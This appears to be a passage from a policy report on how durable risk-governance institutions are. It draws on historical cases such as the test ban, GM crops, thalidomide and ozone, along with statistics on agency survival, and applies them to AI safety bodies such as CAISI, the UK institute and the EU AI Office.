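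A body's location in government probably mattered almost as much as having outside customers. NIH, NASA and the NRC have career staff who stay when presidents change, whereas much of the White House staff turns over. The two explanations are hard to separate with four cases, because the only body without outside customers was also the only one in the White House. The vaccine-funding agency of 2006 is a partial check. It came out of the same concern as the White House teams, but it sat in a permanent department, had companies that depended on its contracts, and lasted longer than any of those teams.

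Theory predicted that bodies founded through inside access would survive but drift from the original risk. The NIH committee fits this prediction, as does the NRC, to the extent that it counts as a case of inside access. Planetary defense survived without drifting, perhaps because no one would benefit from changing its focus. The pandemic office, which Congress founded after COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans, lost its staff although its mission stayed the same.

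Of the AI bodies, the Super Intelligence Force is most like the pandemic office, but unlike that office it has no statute. CAISI sits in a permanent agency, which should help it, but developers can still release a model without its consent. Britain's institute is now close to the prime minister, though its position is safer than a White House team's because most of the officials around it are permanent civil servants. The EU's AI Office is most like the NRC because it can take a model off the market. The NRC's last two years suggest that trouble at the AI Office could show up in who appoints its leaders, how many staff it keeps and whether its instructions start to include helping the industry grow.

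## Earlier technology risks raised by campaigns and disasters

Nuclear fallout, genetically modified crops, the sedative thalidomide and the gases that destroy ozone all alarmed large numbers of people before governments agreed on rules for them. These cases are famous, so like any list of precedents they are subject to survivorship bias. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s partly offsets that bias, because it drew some of the largest crowds in American history but led to hardly any rules.

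### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific scattered radioactive ash over a Japanese fishing boat, and a crew member later died. Within weeks, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. In the United States, opponents of testing founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957. Scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected children's milk teeth and measured their strontium-90, a radioactive isotope in fallout that the body stores as if it were calcium. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the survey's organisers announced in 1963 that children's uptake of the isotope had risen thirty-fold since 1951.

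American leaders felt pressure over nuclear testing long before there was a treaty. OpEdNews (2023) quotes President Eisenhower complaining that the country faced "an extremely difficult world opinion situation", and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warning that the political losses from more tests would outweigh the slight military gains. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated. The talks failed, and the two superpowers resumed testing in September 1961.

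The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both superpowers a new reason to compromise on nuclear testing. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-founder of the campaign group SANE, carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, so one of the campaign's leaders had direct access to both men. The governments could not agree on inspections to detect underground tests, so the treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground testing legal.

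Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that world opinion, pressure from allies and the state of the Soviet programme all shaped the American position. Public alarm therefore explains the appeal of a ban on fallout better than it explains the timing of the 1963 agreement. The archive's editors also conclude that the treaty furthered the arms race by making underground tests routine. The United States conducted more tests after 1963 than before.

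Public interest in nuclear weapons collapsed after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, as the historian Paul Boyer described in *From Activism to Apathy*. The treaty had greatly reduced the radioactive fallout that was building up in children's teeth, and few people marched against the remaining danger of nuclear war.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty has no inspectors, secretariat or budget, and a member can leave on three months' notice. Signatories monitor one another with satellites and air samples. Yet none of the three original parties has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since the treaty took effect, and it stayed in force after the Soviet Union dissolved. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* lists France and China as the major states that did not sign. France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980.

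### The freeze campaign

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that nearly all peace groups supported the idea, as did mainstream churches, professional bodies and trade unions, and that the Democratic Party included it in its presidential platform. On 12 June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated in New York. Most of the states that voted on a freeze that autumn approved it.

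The campaign had less success in Washington. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983, but the Senate never agreed to it. Because the resolution was not binding, House members could support it and still vote later that month to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile, which the House did.

The White House also organised against the campaign. *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* describes an interdepartmental group that officials set up in spring 1982 to regain control of the debate. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield that offered frightened voters a different remedy. He won re-election in a landslide in 1984, and the movement declined.

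Historians disagree about what the campaign achieved. George Bush said in 1992, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd", and credited the arms agreements of his and Reagan's presidencies to American strength. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner rejects this account, citing interviews with Reagan-era officials and former Soviet leaders' denials, including Mikhail Gorbachev's, that American military power had intimidated them. Peterson thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit and ignores its failure to influence policy in Reagan's second term. Peterson also complains that former members wrote much of the movement's history, while historians of Reagan mostly play down the threat it posed to him.

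The timing favours a limited claim about the freeze movement's influence. The movement peaked in 1982 and 1983, when Reagan softened his language and opened talks on long-range weapons. The treaty that abolished the superpowers' medium-range missiles came in 1987, after Gorbachev had taken power and the protests had subsided. Some of Wittner's evidence also concerns the West European protests rather than the American freeze movement. The earliest signs of influence in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* date from 1981, when West European leaders, facing large protests at home, were pressing Washington to negotiate over the medium-range missiles.

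The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign left no agency or statute. It merged with SANE in 1987, and the combined organisation survives as Peace Action. Congress suspended American nuclear testing in 1992, and one of the measure's sponsors, Senator Mark Hatfield, had also sponsored the freeze resolution. But the Soviet Union had collapsed by then, which made a halt much easier to accept. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the agreement that the movement's admirers most want to credit to it, ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew.

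### Modified crops in Europe

Europeans had good reason to distrust food regulators in 1996. In March the British government admitted that BSE, a brain disease of cattle, had probably spread to people. That autumn, American ships brought soya and maize that included unlabelled genetically modified (GM) varieties, and Greenpeace began its first Europe-wide campaign against GM food at about the same time. *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public* (Seifert, 2006) shows that disputes which had previously arisen in one country at a time now broke out almost together. The triggers were the first field trials in Greece and Ireland, the cloned sheep Dolly in Italy, and, in Britain, a scientist's contested claim that GM food could damage health.

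Opposition to GM food rose quickly between 1996 and 1999, from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece, according to Eurobarometer surveys reproduced in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018).

Campaigners against GM food won over supermarkets before they won over most governments. Two Austrian chains declared their products GM-free in late 1996, the British chain Iceland followed in 1998, and by early 1999 all the major British retailers had promised to remove GM ingredients from their own brands. Schurman argues in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* that the structure of the food industry is a main reason the campaign succeeded. Mohorčich argues that suppliers depend on the buyers further down the supply chain, so pressure on a few retailers passed up to food processors and seed companies. Supermarkets could also stay in business by switching to unmodified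 soya, though at some cost.

Governments then used an existing procedure. EU law had required approval for GM crops since 1990, and national governments voted on each application. Austria and Luxembourg banned an approved maize in 1997, France and Greece banned rape seed varieties in 1998, and approvals stopped that year. In June 1999 France, Greece, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until the EU had revised the law. No one formally adopted this halt. When the United States challenged it at the World Trade Organization, a panel still found a general moratorium in effect, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law.

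The revised law, Directive 2001/18, requires a case-by-case assessment of environmental risk and limits approvals to ten years. Just Food reported in 2001 that the directive would not by itself end the halt on GM approvals, because ministers also wanted rules on labelling and traceability. Those rules applied from 18 April 2004. Scott reports in *Euro GM moratorium ends* that the European Commission approved a Syngenta sweetcorn a month later, after national governments had failed to reach a decision.

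The EU also founded the European Food Safety Authority in 2002, mainly in response to BSE and other food scares. The authority assesses GM crops but does not decide whether to approve them. It has generally judged those it assessed to be as safe as conventional crops, so its findings have not helped the campaigners. Most GM crops stayed out of European fields because national governments were reluctant to allow them. Since 2015 those governments have also had the right to ban cultivation on their own territory. By 2019 farmers were growing only one GM crop in the EU, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

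The EU has now agreed to loosen its GM rules for some gene-edited plants. In 2018 its highest court ruled that plants from newer gene-editing techniques fell under the GM laws. Governments asked the European Commission for a study, the Commission proposed lighter rules in 2023, and the EU adopted them on 17 June 2026, to apply from 17 July 2028. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), edited plants are exempt from the GM rules if conventional breeding could have produced the same limited changes, though their seed bags must carry a label. Plants that tolerate herbicides or make their own insecticide cannot qualify, and those were the main traits of the crops that campaigners fought in the 1990s.

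According to EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), critics argued that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. The earlier *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* had concluded that campaigners had deflected the Commission "for a time" and would find this harder to repeat as world markets changed.

The crop laws still do well on the durability test. They are EU legislation, national authorities can keep an unapproved crop off the market, the food authority has its own budget, and the system has outlasted several Commissions. It was weakened when a definition written in 2001 had to be applied to a technique developed later.

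### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

The American law that makes companies prove a drug works grew out of an inquiry into drug prices. An earlier act, passed in 1938 in response to a medicine that had poisoned more than a hundred people, required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. They could sell the drug if the agency did not object within 60 days.

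Spending on prescription drugs became a source of economic stress in the 1950s, and the Federal Trade Commission investigated the antibiotics business in 1958 (Wilkening, 2019, *The price of pills*). The next year Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings in the subcommittee on antitrust and monopoly, which he chaired. According to an FDA account, the agency's historian John Swann thinks Kefauver was concerned at the time that patients paid too much and that advertising misled them. Kefauver's 1961 bill would have required proof that drugs were effective and forced companies to license their patents to competitors after three years. By June 1962 his opponents in committee, with help from the Kennedy administration, had removed much of it.

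Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere had given to pregnant women for nausea, caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused since 1960 to approve it without better evidence, although the company had given samples to more than a thousand doctors. Kefauver's staff alerted a *Washington Post* reporter, and the paper published Kelsey's story on 15 July 1962. This fits Schattschneider's rule that the losing side has reason to widen a conflict. Both houses passed a restored bill with no votes against it, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

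FDA's *Part III*, a history of the agency, credits Kefauver's hearings with much of the law's content and the averted thalidomide disaster with its passage. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market using the powers of the 1938 act, so a law that responded only to this case might have done little more than tighten the rules on drug samples. Congress did add a requirement that patients in drug trials give their consent, but the main new rule, that a company must supply substantial evidence of a drug's effectiveness, came from the existing bill. The law also gave the FDA control of prescription drug advertising, provided for regular factory inspections and kept new drugs off the market until the agency approved them.

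The focusing event helped Kefauver pass the strong law he had prepared, but without a remedy for high drug prices, the problem he had started with. Compulsory licensing of patents, the part most likely to lower prices, was dropped because frightened parents were asking for safe drugs, not cheap ones. Similarly, if a cyberattack prompts Congress to pass a bill on loss of control over AI, the bill could lose the provisions that address loss of control.

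The case combines an insider's proposal with a public scare. It is not outside initiation, because Kefauver held office and no organised campaign began it. But he worked through public hearings and newspapers, and had failed to win over his colleagues by other means.

The 1962 law meets every part of the durability test. It is a statute, and nobody may sell a new drug without the FDA's consent. Congress funds the agency, and manufacturers have also paid fees since 1992. The law has survived twelve changes of president. It also ordered a review of drugs approved since 1938, which led the FDA to remove more than a thousand ineffective products. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs, and Congress and the FDA have since created faster paths to approval. Companies have pushed for speed far more than for repeal, perhaps because FDA approval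 also helps them sell their drugs.

### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a calculation that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. They publicised the warning with help from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. They estimated that a 10 per cent loss of ozone could cause up to 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and called for a boycott and a ban. Many consumers stopped buying aerosols, and in 1975 the large manufacturer Johnson Wax gave up CFCs. In March 1978, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993), federal agencies banned them as propellants in spray cans. Nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone caused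 by CFCs.

Specialists raised the issue, as counts of press and congressional attention to ozone also suggest. But they went to the public early, so the American stage of this case is closer to outside initiation than to inside access. That stage dealt with the easy part of the problem, because deodorants could use another propellant. Refrigerators and air conditioners had no ready substitute for their coolant, and manufacturers held off further rules for several years.

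In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. The following year DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, accepted the idea of international limits but still resisted deep cuts. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* quotes a March 1988 letter to the Senate in which DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, denied that the science pointed to "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month, after a scientific panel confirmed ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

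Maxwell (1997) attributes the shape of the international ozone rules to DuPont's economic interests, the political effect of the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home. A purely American law would have put the company at a disadvantage against European rivals, whereas a treaty would bind them all and create a market for more expensive substitutes that DuPont was well placed to sell. Falkner (2005) argues more generally that firms help to create such rules because they control the technology that makes compliance possible. Campaigners still mattered, because without them the threat of American regulation would have been much weaker and DuPont would have had less reason to want a treaty.

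The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It committed them to halve their use of certain CFCs by 1998, which was too little to save the ozone layer. Several features allowed it to grow:

- Members meet every year and can speed up the schedule for a listed chemical by a vote that binds them all, without ratifying anything again.
- Amendments add new chemicals. A 1990 amendment extended the list, and members agreed the same year to end CFC use entirely by 2000. They later moved the date for rich countries to 1996.
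- Members restrict trade in the listed chemicals with countries that stay outside.
- A fund, set up in 1990, pays developing countries' costs.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and do not destroy ozone but warm the climate. The protocol's work on the original risk is nearly complete. The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty, reports that countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

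Funding is a growing weakness. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, down from $965 million for the previous three years, and only $360 million of it is new. The treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the agreed sum covers at most 57 per cent of it.

Enforcement of the Montreal Protocol relies on national law, trade restrictions and a committee that deals with countries that miss their targets. Scientists who sample the air provide an independent check. In 2018 they detected new emissions of a banned CFC. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. They have now found more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, in the air than countries' reports can explain. At the November meeting, members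 asked for further analysis and encouraged one another to share data, but could not agree on measures to strengthen the protocol's institutions and curb illegal trade.

### Laws, enforcers and alternatives

| Outcome | Who can enforce it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban treaty, 1963 | No agency; members watch one another | The original parties have kept it; underground tests continued for decades |
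| House freeze resolution, 1983 | Nobody | No effect in law |
| EU crop rules, 2001 to 2004 | National authorities and the Commission | In force; lighter rules for some edited plants from 2028 |
| US drug law, 1962 | The FDA | In force and still central to drug approval |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | National authorities, with trade restrictions | Much stricter than at the start; less money from 2027 |

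In these cases, outside pressure seems to have had lasting effects mainly where it produced a law with an enforcer. The drug, crop and ozone rules all gave somebody the power to refuse a product, while the freeze drew the biggest crowds and achieved the least. The test ban is an exception, since it has been law for more than sixty years without any body to enforce it. The halt in European crop approvals is a lesser exception. It lasted almost six years with no legal basis, though five governments with blocking votes effectively enforced it while they agreed.

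The test ban needed no agency because an explosion in the atmosphere is very hard to hide. It also let the armed forces keep testing underground. Several of the other controls also left those who had to obey them an acceptable alternative. DuPont could sell substitutes, and supermarkets could buy unmodified soya. The freeze would have stopped new weapons and offered their builders nothing in return. Drug companies had no alternative to proving that their products worked, and there the FDA's power to refuse approval mattered most.

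The crop rules fit the prediction that outside initiation produces institutions that are easier to weaken than to abolish. The Montreal Protocol does not fit it. The protocol became stricter for three decades because the largest producers stood to gain from stricter rules and because members could tighten the schedule by a vote.

An agreement on frontier AI would lack the test ban's main advantage, detection from a distance. Training a model leaves no radioactive cloud for other countries to sample, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is computing. Checking compliance with the principles Burnham wants in a Manchester Compact would therefore require inspectors or testers with a right of entry. A law that covered only the release of dangerous models would also let developers keep using them internally, much as the test ban let the nuclear powers move their tests underground.

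## How long public bodies survive: the statistics

Political scientists' counts of how often American government bodies close differ widely. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* found that about 15 per cent of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 had gone by 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 251 of the 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 had closed by 1997. That is 59 per cent, which is also the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, but Lewis's article gives 62 per cent.

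### Why the two counts disagree

Much of the gap comes from which agencies each author counted. Kaufman compared the agencies of 1923 with those of 1973, so his lists leave out any agency that opened and closed between those years. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, followed 63 bodies that President Franklin Roosevelt's government set up between 1933 and 1936. Of these, 34 lasted no more than 12 years, so Kaufman's comparison would miss them.

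Kaufman's starting list also consisted mostly of old bodies that carried out core state tasks, and he admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity". He looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may last longer than independent ones.

Lewis's list is biased in the opposite direction. None of its agencies was more than 52 years old, so it is weak evidence of how long established bodies last. Lewis also counted an agency as closed if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if many of its staff stayed on. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it abolished four smaller narcotics agencies. All four count as closures, although Lewis (2004) acknowledges in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that supporters of drug policing had gained a stronger agency. A change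 of name or a transfer of the whole agency does not count as a closure, so CAISI and the British institute would both be survivors in Lewis's data.

Glor (2013) reviewed studies of organisations' death rates and found that the American federal government had the highest average, above private firms. Comparisons across sectors are rough, because reorganising an agency is different from a firm going bankrupt. But the review does not support the idea that government bodies are unusually hard to close.

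### How survival analysis works

The share of bodies that have closed depends on how long researchers watched them. Survival analysis accounts for this by estimating the hazard rate, which is the chance that a body still open at the start of a year will close during it. Researchers calculate this rate by dividing the number of closures by the number of years they observed each body, added up across all the bodies.

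Some bodies are still open when the data end, and statisticians call these right-censored. Survival analysis counts the years they have been open but doesn't count them as closures. Suppose one body closes after 4 years, another closes after 10, and a third is still open after 11. That gives 2 closures in 25 years of operation, or 8 per cent a year. Leaving out the third body (2 in 14, or 14 per cent) or treating it as closed (3 in 25, or 12 per cent) would make the rate too high.

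Lewis's 2002 data contain 251 closures in 6,477 agency-years, or 3.9 per cent a year. Kaufman's closure rate of 15 per cent over fifty years is about 0.3 per cent a year, a twelfth of Lewis's rate.

A public body with a 4 per cent chance of closing each year has a 66 per cent chance of lasting ten years (0.96^10). If the yearly chance is 8 per cent, it has a 43 per cent chance of lasting that long (0.92^10).

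These calculations assume the same risk of closure every year, but the risk changes with age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that it peaks about five years after a body's founding. They argue that politicians wait to learn how an agency performs because closing it is costly and irreversible. The oldest AI safety institutes are only three years old, so if they follow this pattern, their risk of closure has yet to peak.

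### Elections and statutes

To find out what makes closure more likely, Lewis used a Cox model. This method estimates how much a factor, such as a hostile president, multiplies the yearly risk, without assuming how that risk changes as a body ages. The 2002 results were:

- A president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's founding raised the risk by about 67 per cent.
- The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when the parties shared power.
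- A complete turnover, from one party's control of both branches to the other's, raised it by 236 per cent.
- Agencies with a statute were about half as likely to close as those that rested on executive action.
- War more than doubled the risk, because presidents reorganise the government to fight.

The 2004 article estimated that a statute raises an agency's chance of surviving fifteen years by 10 to 15 percentage points, and of surviving fifty years by 20 to 30 points. Agencies exempt from the normal White House budget review also lasted longer, with almost a 60 per cent chance of surviving fifty years, against 20 per cent for others. Regulators had a 48 per cent chance, against 25 per cent for other agencies.

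Lewis thinks agencies created by law last longer than those created by order partly because a law is harder to repeal than an order is to withdraw, and partly because agencies that presidents cannot easily control tend to act as Congress would like, which gives Congress less reason to close them. To support the second reason, Lewis notes that agencies whose leaders must come from both parties last longer, even though that requirement does little to make closure harder. This evidence is indirect, since Lewis had no measure of what the agencies did.

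### Ten years under two parties

Lewis's rates can replace the round numbers in the ten-year sums, with some assumptions. Statutory agencies were 42 per cent of the total but lasted longer, so the calculation below assumes they account for half of all agency-years. An average annual risk of 3.9 per cent then implies about 5.2 per cent for agencies created by executive action and 2.6 per cent for those with a statute. Presidents from a different party were in office for about 46 per cent of the agency-years. Splitting each rate accordingly gives the first two rows below.

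| | Executive action | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk while the founding party holds the presidency | 4% | 2% |
| Yearly risk under the other party | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Chance of lasting ten years with no change of party | 66% | 82% |
| Chance of lasting ten years if the party changes after four | 56% | 75% |

A change of party lowers the chance of survival by ten percentage points for a body that rests on executive action. Lacking a statute lowers it more, by 16 to 19 points. In the worst case, a complete turnover would raise the annual risk of closure from 4 per cent to about 13 per cent, and a quarter of such bodies would close within two years.

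The table probably overstates the value of a statute. The 2004 estimate, a gain of 10 to 15 points after fifteen years, is smaller because it separates the statute's effect from that of other protections that often come with it. The table also describes the average late-twentieth-century agency, so it is only a starting point for judging a body like CAISI.

### Evidence from other bodies and countries

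Roosevelt's New Deal agencies fit this pattern less well. Only 16 of the 63 were left by 2007, and a Democratic president and Congress had abolished 83 per cent of those that closed. The Democrats were in power throughout the agencies' first decade, and some of the agencies had finished their work. The eight relief agencies, which dealt with poverty and unemployment during the Depression, lasted about eight years on average.

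The 25 New Deal bodies created by law had lasted 37 years on average, against 23 for the rest. But once Boin and colleagues controlled for other features, creation by law had no statistically significant effect, though with only 63 bodies a moderate effect would be easy to miss. They also found that bodies outside the existing bureaucracy were at greater risk of termination for about the first five and a half years and at lower risk afterwards. An ordinary Cox model would hide this reversal because it assumes that a factor multiplies the risk equally at every age.

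Political scientists followed Britain's executive agencies, semi-independent units of government departments, from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted heavy media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Financial autonomy gave some protection. These findings suggest that a change of minister, even without an election, could put the UK's AI Security Institute at risk, and that the publicity that helps create a body may later make it more likely to be closed.

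Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in their study of agency closures in a parliamentary system, distinguish closing an agency from ending its policy. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the commission's remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. Policies can also end while the agency that ran them stays open.

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, therefore counted spending programmes instead of agencies, covering all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Congress was most likely to end, restructure or cut a programme when its party make-up differed greatly from when it passed the programme. Closures spiked in the first year of Ronald Reagan's presidency, for example. Programmes became harder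 to change after about a decade. Patashnik, the political scientist who studied why reforms fade, told the Niskanen Center that in its first ten years a programme has a 4 to 5 per cent chance each year of changing or ending. At that rate, 60 to 66 per cent would last the decade unchanged. The programme figures include restructuring, so they aren't directly comparable with Lewis's closure rates.

### Changing the mission

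Only one of these studies measured mission change directly. Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, followed 142 independent federal agencies from 1933 to 2011, and 52 per cent of them closed. For each year, they compared an agency's official statement of purpose with the previous year's and counted the additions and removals. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission, and 13 changed it at least 20 times.

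Changing mission had no detectable overall effect on an agency's survival, but the timing of the change relative to new legislation mattered. Agencies that changed their mission a year before Congress passed a law affecting them were about seven times as likely to close as others. Those that changed it two years after such a law were much less likely to close. The researchers conclude that an agency does best to wait for Congress to act and then respond.

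That advice may be too strong. Early changes were rare, at about 1 per cent of the agency-years, so the sevenfold figure depends on few cases. Changing the mission may also be a symptom of danger rather than a cause, since an agency in trouble might rewrite its mission to save itself, and Congress might then step in because of the same trouble. The count also misses any drift that never reaches the official statement.

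Agencies with small budgets were also about three times as likely to close. On a four-step scale of legal origin, from an act of Congress down to a departmental order, each step down raised the risk of closure by more than 50%. A sunset clause, which sets an end date or limits an agency to one task, more than doubled the risk, though such clauses had shown no significant effect in the smaller New Deal group.

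Federal agencies with broader portfolios were more likely to expand into new issues, according to Connor Dye's paper for the June 2026 conference of the Comparative Agendas Project, an international research network that codes what governments pay attention to. The abstract, in the conference programme CAP (2026), says Dye studied 959,325 regulations that 105 agencies issued between 1970 and 2024. Dye measured how evenly each agency's regulations were spread across policy topics and identified new issues from words that had not appeared in a topic before. Dye argues that agencies with broader portfolios can more credibly present an emerging problem as part of their existing authority.

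This suggests that a broad regulator could extend its work to AI risk without waiting for a law. The 2016 study of mission change suggests that moving ahead of Congress can endanger an agency. These findings are compatible, because an agency can regulate a new subject without rewriting its mission. However, Dye's paper does not track whether the agencies survived, and new words in a regulation may describe an old problem.

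### The missing variable

None of these datasets records who first raised the issue that led to an agency or programme. They show that legal form is associated with survival, but not whether an agency that campaigners won lasts longer than one that an adviser or president proposed.

The statute's apparent effect may include some effect of the route. Lewis wanted to measure how much support an agency had from the groups it served, but no such measure existed, so the 2004 article used the agency's type of work as a substitute. If campaigns tend to produce both statutes and loyal defenders, some of the statute's estimated effect is due to the defenders.

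Lewis's estimates allow a rough calculation of how much legal form alone could make survival rates differ between the routes. Suppose, as in the invented comparison of campaigns and leaders, that 80 per cent of the bodies produced by campaigns have statutes, compared with 20 per cent of those produced by leaders. A statute adds 10 to 15 percentage points to the chance of surviving fifteen years, so the gap between the routes would be 0.6 times that, or 6 to 9 points. Detecting a gap of that size would take roughly 500 to 1,100 bodies from each route, while Lewis's list for the whole American government over half a century has 426 in total.
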